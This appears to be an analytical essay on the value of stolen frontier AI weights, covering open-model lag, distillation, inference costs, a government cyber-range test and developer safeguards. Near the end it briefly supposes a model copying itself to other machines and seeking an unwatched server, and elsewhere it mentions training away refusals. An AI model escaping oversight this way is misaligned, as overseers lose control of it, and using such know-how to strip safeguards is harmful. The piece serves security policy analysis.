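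Suppose a thief runs 48 agents that each do $100 worth of work a day, and each would do $80 worth using a free model. If the free models catch up steadily over 90 days, the average difference is $10 per agent per day and the total gain is $43,200, which might not cover the engineers' pay. If the free models can't do the job at all until day 90, the difference stays at $100 and the gain is $432,000. A stolen model is therefore worth most for jobs that the alternatives can't do.

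Any time the thief spends rebuilding missing parts is subtracted from T. In the first example, five weeks of set-up would reduce the thief's gain by 63%, because the lead is largest at the start.

The formula doesn't fit a thief who needs the model only once, to cause a disaster. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo granted that the arrival of better models matters for competition between countries. But if someone can use a stolen model to cause a disaster, it doesn't help that its developer has a better one a few months later.

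### What the thief could use instead

Open-weight models are the main alternative, and they are about three months behind the best public closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day a public closed model reached each major open model's score on an index of benchmarks. A closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

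A general index can hide larger gaps. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index from the same company, Artificial Analysis, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In hacking, open models are further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison that Epoch AI published in October, found that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. (K3.1 Pro's weights weren't out yet.)

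The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, even without meaning to, so the private figure may be closer to the gap a thief would notice in real work.

A company can also get some of a closed model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes four uses for those outputs: providing training examples, recording step-by-step reasoning, cleaning other data, and grading a new model's answers during reinforcement learning. None of these requires access to the weights, and the closed model's owner supplies the chips that generate the data.

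In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies say such campaigns form the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy and make development much faster and cheaper, but their summary doesn't put a number on either.

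The scale of distillation is easier to estimate than its benefit. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which one researcher converts to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. If the three companies split these equally, each would have 8 to 21 times the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't distill if it didn't work, which is a good reason to think it helps but doesn't show how much.

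If the agencies are right, distillation reduces the value of stolen weights for everybody, because Moonshot and Z.AI publish their models. But someone with the weights avoids several problems that a company faces when it distils. The company still has to train a model of its own, developers usually hide the full reasoning, and their safeguards block some answers. It also can't distil an unreleased model.

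### Who pays for the thinking

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights become less valuable if models get their ability from longer thinking. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mostly by spending more on training. Reasoning models can also improve by using more computing power on each question. Ord considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power per task grows 100-fold. Ord's rule of thumb implies that this growth would improve a model about as much as 25 times more training.

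In that future, a thief avoids only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year as chips and algorithms improve. The thief still has to pay for inference. Suppose training costs $100 million and the thief wants to do $50 million worth of inference. Stealing the model cuts the total from $150 million to $50 million. If every task needs 100 times as much inference, stealing the model cuts the total from $5.1 billion to $5 billion, a saving of 2%.

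The number of copies falls as well. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run millions of copies of it. If each task took 100 times as much computing, the same chips could do only 1% as much work, running either fewer copies or slower ones. A thief with fewer chips would see the same percentage drop.

Ord points out that all this depends on where the extra inference is used, because a developer can also use it during training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched thousands of positions to choose each move, and its developers then trained the network to predict the result of that search. The improved network could find a good move with much less searching. Each repetition made the network stronger. Anyone who stole the final network would get the benefit of all those searches without having to run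 them.

Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar effect. Moonshot paid for K3's practice attempts in more than 51 million sandboxes, and whatever K3 learned from them is in the weights. Current models combine long training with long thinking, so Ord's argument applies to only part of their ability. Inference is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

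Ord's argument also applies only to heavy use. The thief's inference bill exceeds the cost of training only if the stolen model is used roughly as heavily as today's leading models. A thief who wants to break into one company needs far less inference.

### Breaking into a network for $168

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently measured what such a break-in costs. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of a fictional research company. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak route. The model started with a connection to the network and no login details. It had to recover a scrambled copy of the password for the research department's main administrator account, which would give it control of the department's Windows machines.

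| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

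A thief would probably pay more than $168. If the stolen model fitted on eight B300 chips and ran at the same speed, an attack that occupied the whole server for 15.4 hours would cost $616 at $40 an hour. A criminal could still earn far more than that from a company's secrets.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A fault in the router also let the models reach protected systems that they should have had to break into first.

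Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models had no internet access, and that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes the test unrealistic for most users but close to a thief's situation, because a stolen model would run without outside filters and perhaps without refusals.

Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was less alarming. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The model also scored only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a thief using it to attack a well-guarded company might get in and then be caught.

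GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the most important result for judging what a thief would gain. The model came out in July, only about four months before GPT-6.2 Astra, and it failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. If open models are still 6 to 7 months behind in hacking, the best of them is probably no better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI hasn't published results for any open model on this network, but with a lead of a few months, a stolen model could succeed every time at something open models always fail to do.

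### Three thieves

Banerjee lists several reasons to steal weights, including misuse, selling the model, and speeding up AI research. How much a thief would gain from each depends on who the thief is. The judgments below assume that the model is about the size of K3 and that the thief has the whole model folder.

| Thief | Hacking | Selling access | AI research | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
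| Criminal group, one server | Large for a few months | Probably a loss | Almost nothing | People who can set up the model and keep it hidden |
| Mid-sized state, about 1,000 chips | Large, especially for spying | Perhaps one valuable sale | Small | Experience of training large models |
| China, large clusters | Moderate | Small and risky | Possibly very large, with an unreleased model | Spare chips for experiments |

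**A criminal group with one server** could make about 47 attack attempts a month, running them one at a time, if each took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The group would struggle to choose that many targets, handle the stolen data and collect the ransoms, so more chips wouldn't help it much.

The group can already use open-weight models for free. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before most users receive them, and the model worked backwards from those fixes. If such attacks are enough for the group, it doesn't need stolen weights. The stolen model would help mainly where nobody has published a fix.

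The group could also try to misuse the paid service, but this is getting harder. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts across conversations. A group with its own copy would escape this monitoring but would need extra chips and some skill to train away the refusals.

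Selling access would probably lose money. In the LMSYS test, eight chips generated 541 tokens per second, or about 47 million a day. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. At that price, the group would earn about $470 a day from output, while renting the chips would cost $960. Charging for input as well would reduce the loss. The group could charge more if its customers wanted a model without safeguards, but every new customer would make the group easier for the police to find.

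One server is also far too small for AI research. The group's main difficulties would still be finding engineers and keeping the server hidden. If the group had only the weight file for an unusual model, it might spend its whole lead trying to get the model to produce sensible text.

**A mid-sized state with 1,000 chips** could run 125 copies of a model like K3. If each copy worked on one target at a time, they could make about 5,800 attempts a month. A spy agency has more use for this than a gang does, because it has many targets and employs analysts to read what it steals. It also wants to stay inside a network for months, and AISI didn't test whether a model can do that.

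A state can't compete with the developer in selling access to the public. Banerjee gives the example of Russia, which has too few chips and can't serve each customer as cheaply as a large American company can. If the stolen model were unreleased and unusually good, the developer could respond by releasing its own best model.

Selling the weights themselves might pay better. Banerjee suggests that another government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the price makes sense when free models are only a few months behind. Few countries would want to buy, and the first buyer could resell the file, so the seller would probably get a good price only once. A missing tokenizer or an unpublished layer would lower that price, because the buyer couldn't confirm that the model worked.

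The state could adapt the model to its own language or military documents. To speed up AI research in general, it would need chips for the agents to test their ideas on, and 1,000 chips wouldn't be enough to test many of them. It would also need people who had trained large models.

**China.** With 100,000 suitable chips, China could run hundreds of thousands of agents. CNAS warns that better Chinese AI would help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has gained access to critical American infrastructure, work faster and with less risk of detection. But China already has skilled hackers and companies with models close to the frontier, so each copy of a stolen model would add less than it would for a country with neither.

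Selling access openly would be awkward because the developer could recognise its model. Banerjee thinks the diplomatic consequences would deter a state from admitting the theft. Serving the model to customers would also tie up scarce chips.

Using the stolen model as a teacher would make more sense. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests that Chinese developers could distil a stolen American model into smaller, cheaper ones that need fewer chips. The new models would also have different weights, so their origin would be harder to prove. Unlike a customer, the thief could record the teacher's full reasoning and the probability it gave to every token.

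### Models that nobody has released

According to the opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, America's unreleased models are a more important target than its public ones. They have a larger lead over free models, and that lead starts before the public knows they exist. A developer may also be using such a model to do AI research. Banerjee imagines a future model that makes its owner's research five times as fast, and thinks a country that stole it could overtake the leader much more easily.

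The thief probably wouldn't get the full fivefold increase, because agents can't speed up the time an experiment spends on the chips. If experiments take up a share w of the research time and agents do everything else s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Suppose the agents make all research work except waiting for experiments ten times as fast. A company that spends 10% of its time waiting would speed up about 5.3 times, while a company with fewer chips that spends half its time waiting would speed up only 1.8 times. In six months, the first would do research that used to take it 32 months, and the second would do research that used to take it 11. The second company would still gain five months, which is about the entire lag of open models.

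*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 with a forecast of AI companies' security, includes a theft of this kind. In early 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the pace of its American developer's algorithmic progress. Before that, the Chinese government had to choose between stealing a weaker model immediately and waiting for a better one, because the developer would tighten its security after a theft. Banerjee also thinks a thief might get only one chance, though poor security could easily allow more. The choice in the scenario is real, but the scenario is speculative and isn't evidence that a theft would work out this way.

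An unreleased model is also harder to run. The thief can't check it against a paid service or published scores, and the newest model is the most likely to contain unpublished layers. Its post-training may be unfinished. A model that the developer's own staff already use would be a better target because its serving code already exists. For long-term gain, the thief would also want the methods used to develop the model.

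Banerjee's last two possible thieves are activists and the model itself. An activist who published the weights would need no chips, because thousands of strangers would get the model running, as they did with LLaMA. Everyone would gain, including the gang with one server. A model that copied itself to other machines would need the same chips and software as any other thief. A model good enough to escape could probably write much of the software, so its main problem would be finding a large server that nobody was watching.

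### What developers could keep back

A developer could store the code, configuration and tokenizer on different systems from the weights and give few people access to both. It could also replace the tensor names with random ones. This takes little effort, and a thief who copied only a backup of the weights would have to rebuild the missing parts. If the model has unpublished layers, rebuilding them could take much of T.

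The weights and code can't be kept completely separate, because a machine that serves the model needs the weights and some form of the code at the same time. Employees also remember how the model works. If the design is close to published ones, a thief with good coding agents may need only days to fill in what is missing.

The developer could go further by tying the model to particular hardware. A chip could hold a secret key and decrypt the weights only inside itself, so a copy of the encrypted file would be useless elsewhere. This would not protect against a thief who gets the weights after decryption. To leave even that thief with an incomplete model, the developer could keep a small part of it, such as one layer, inside a protected device that never reveals that part.

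Both approaches have weaknesses. Every token would have to pass through the protected device, which could slow the service down. A well-equipped thief might train a replacement for a small missing part, much as researchers fit a model with a new tokenizer. The hardware can also leak its secrets. Nevo describes chips that use different amounts of power to multiply and square numbers, so an attacker who measures the power can work out an encryption key. Nevo also says that the built-in software of AI chips usually goes unaudited. Hardware protection would probably stop a gang, but a major intelligence agency might get around it.

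Controlling chips reduces the number of copies a thief can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States could therefore run about seven copies of a model for each one in China. This gap matters most for AI research, which needs chips for both agents and experiments.

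Some chips get past the controls, however. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $50,000 each, that is 60,000 chips, enough to run 7,500 copies of a model like K3. New AI computing capacity is also doubling every nine months, so older chips will become easier to find. Export controls do even less against a criminal group that rents a single server in a country where the chips are legal. To stop that group, the cloud company would have to check its customers' identities and notice what they are running.
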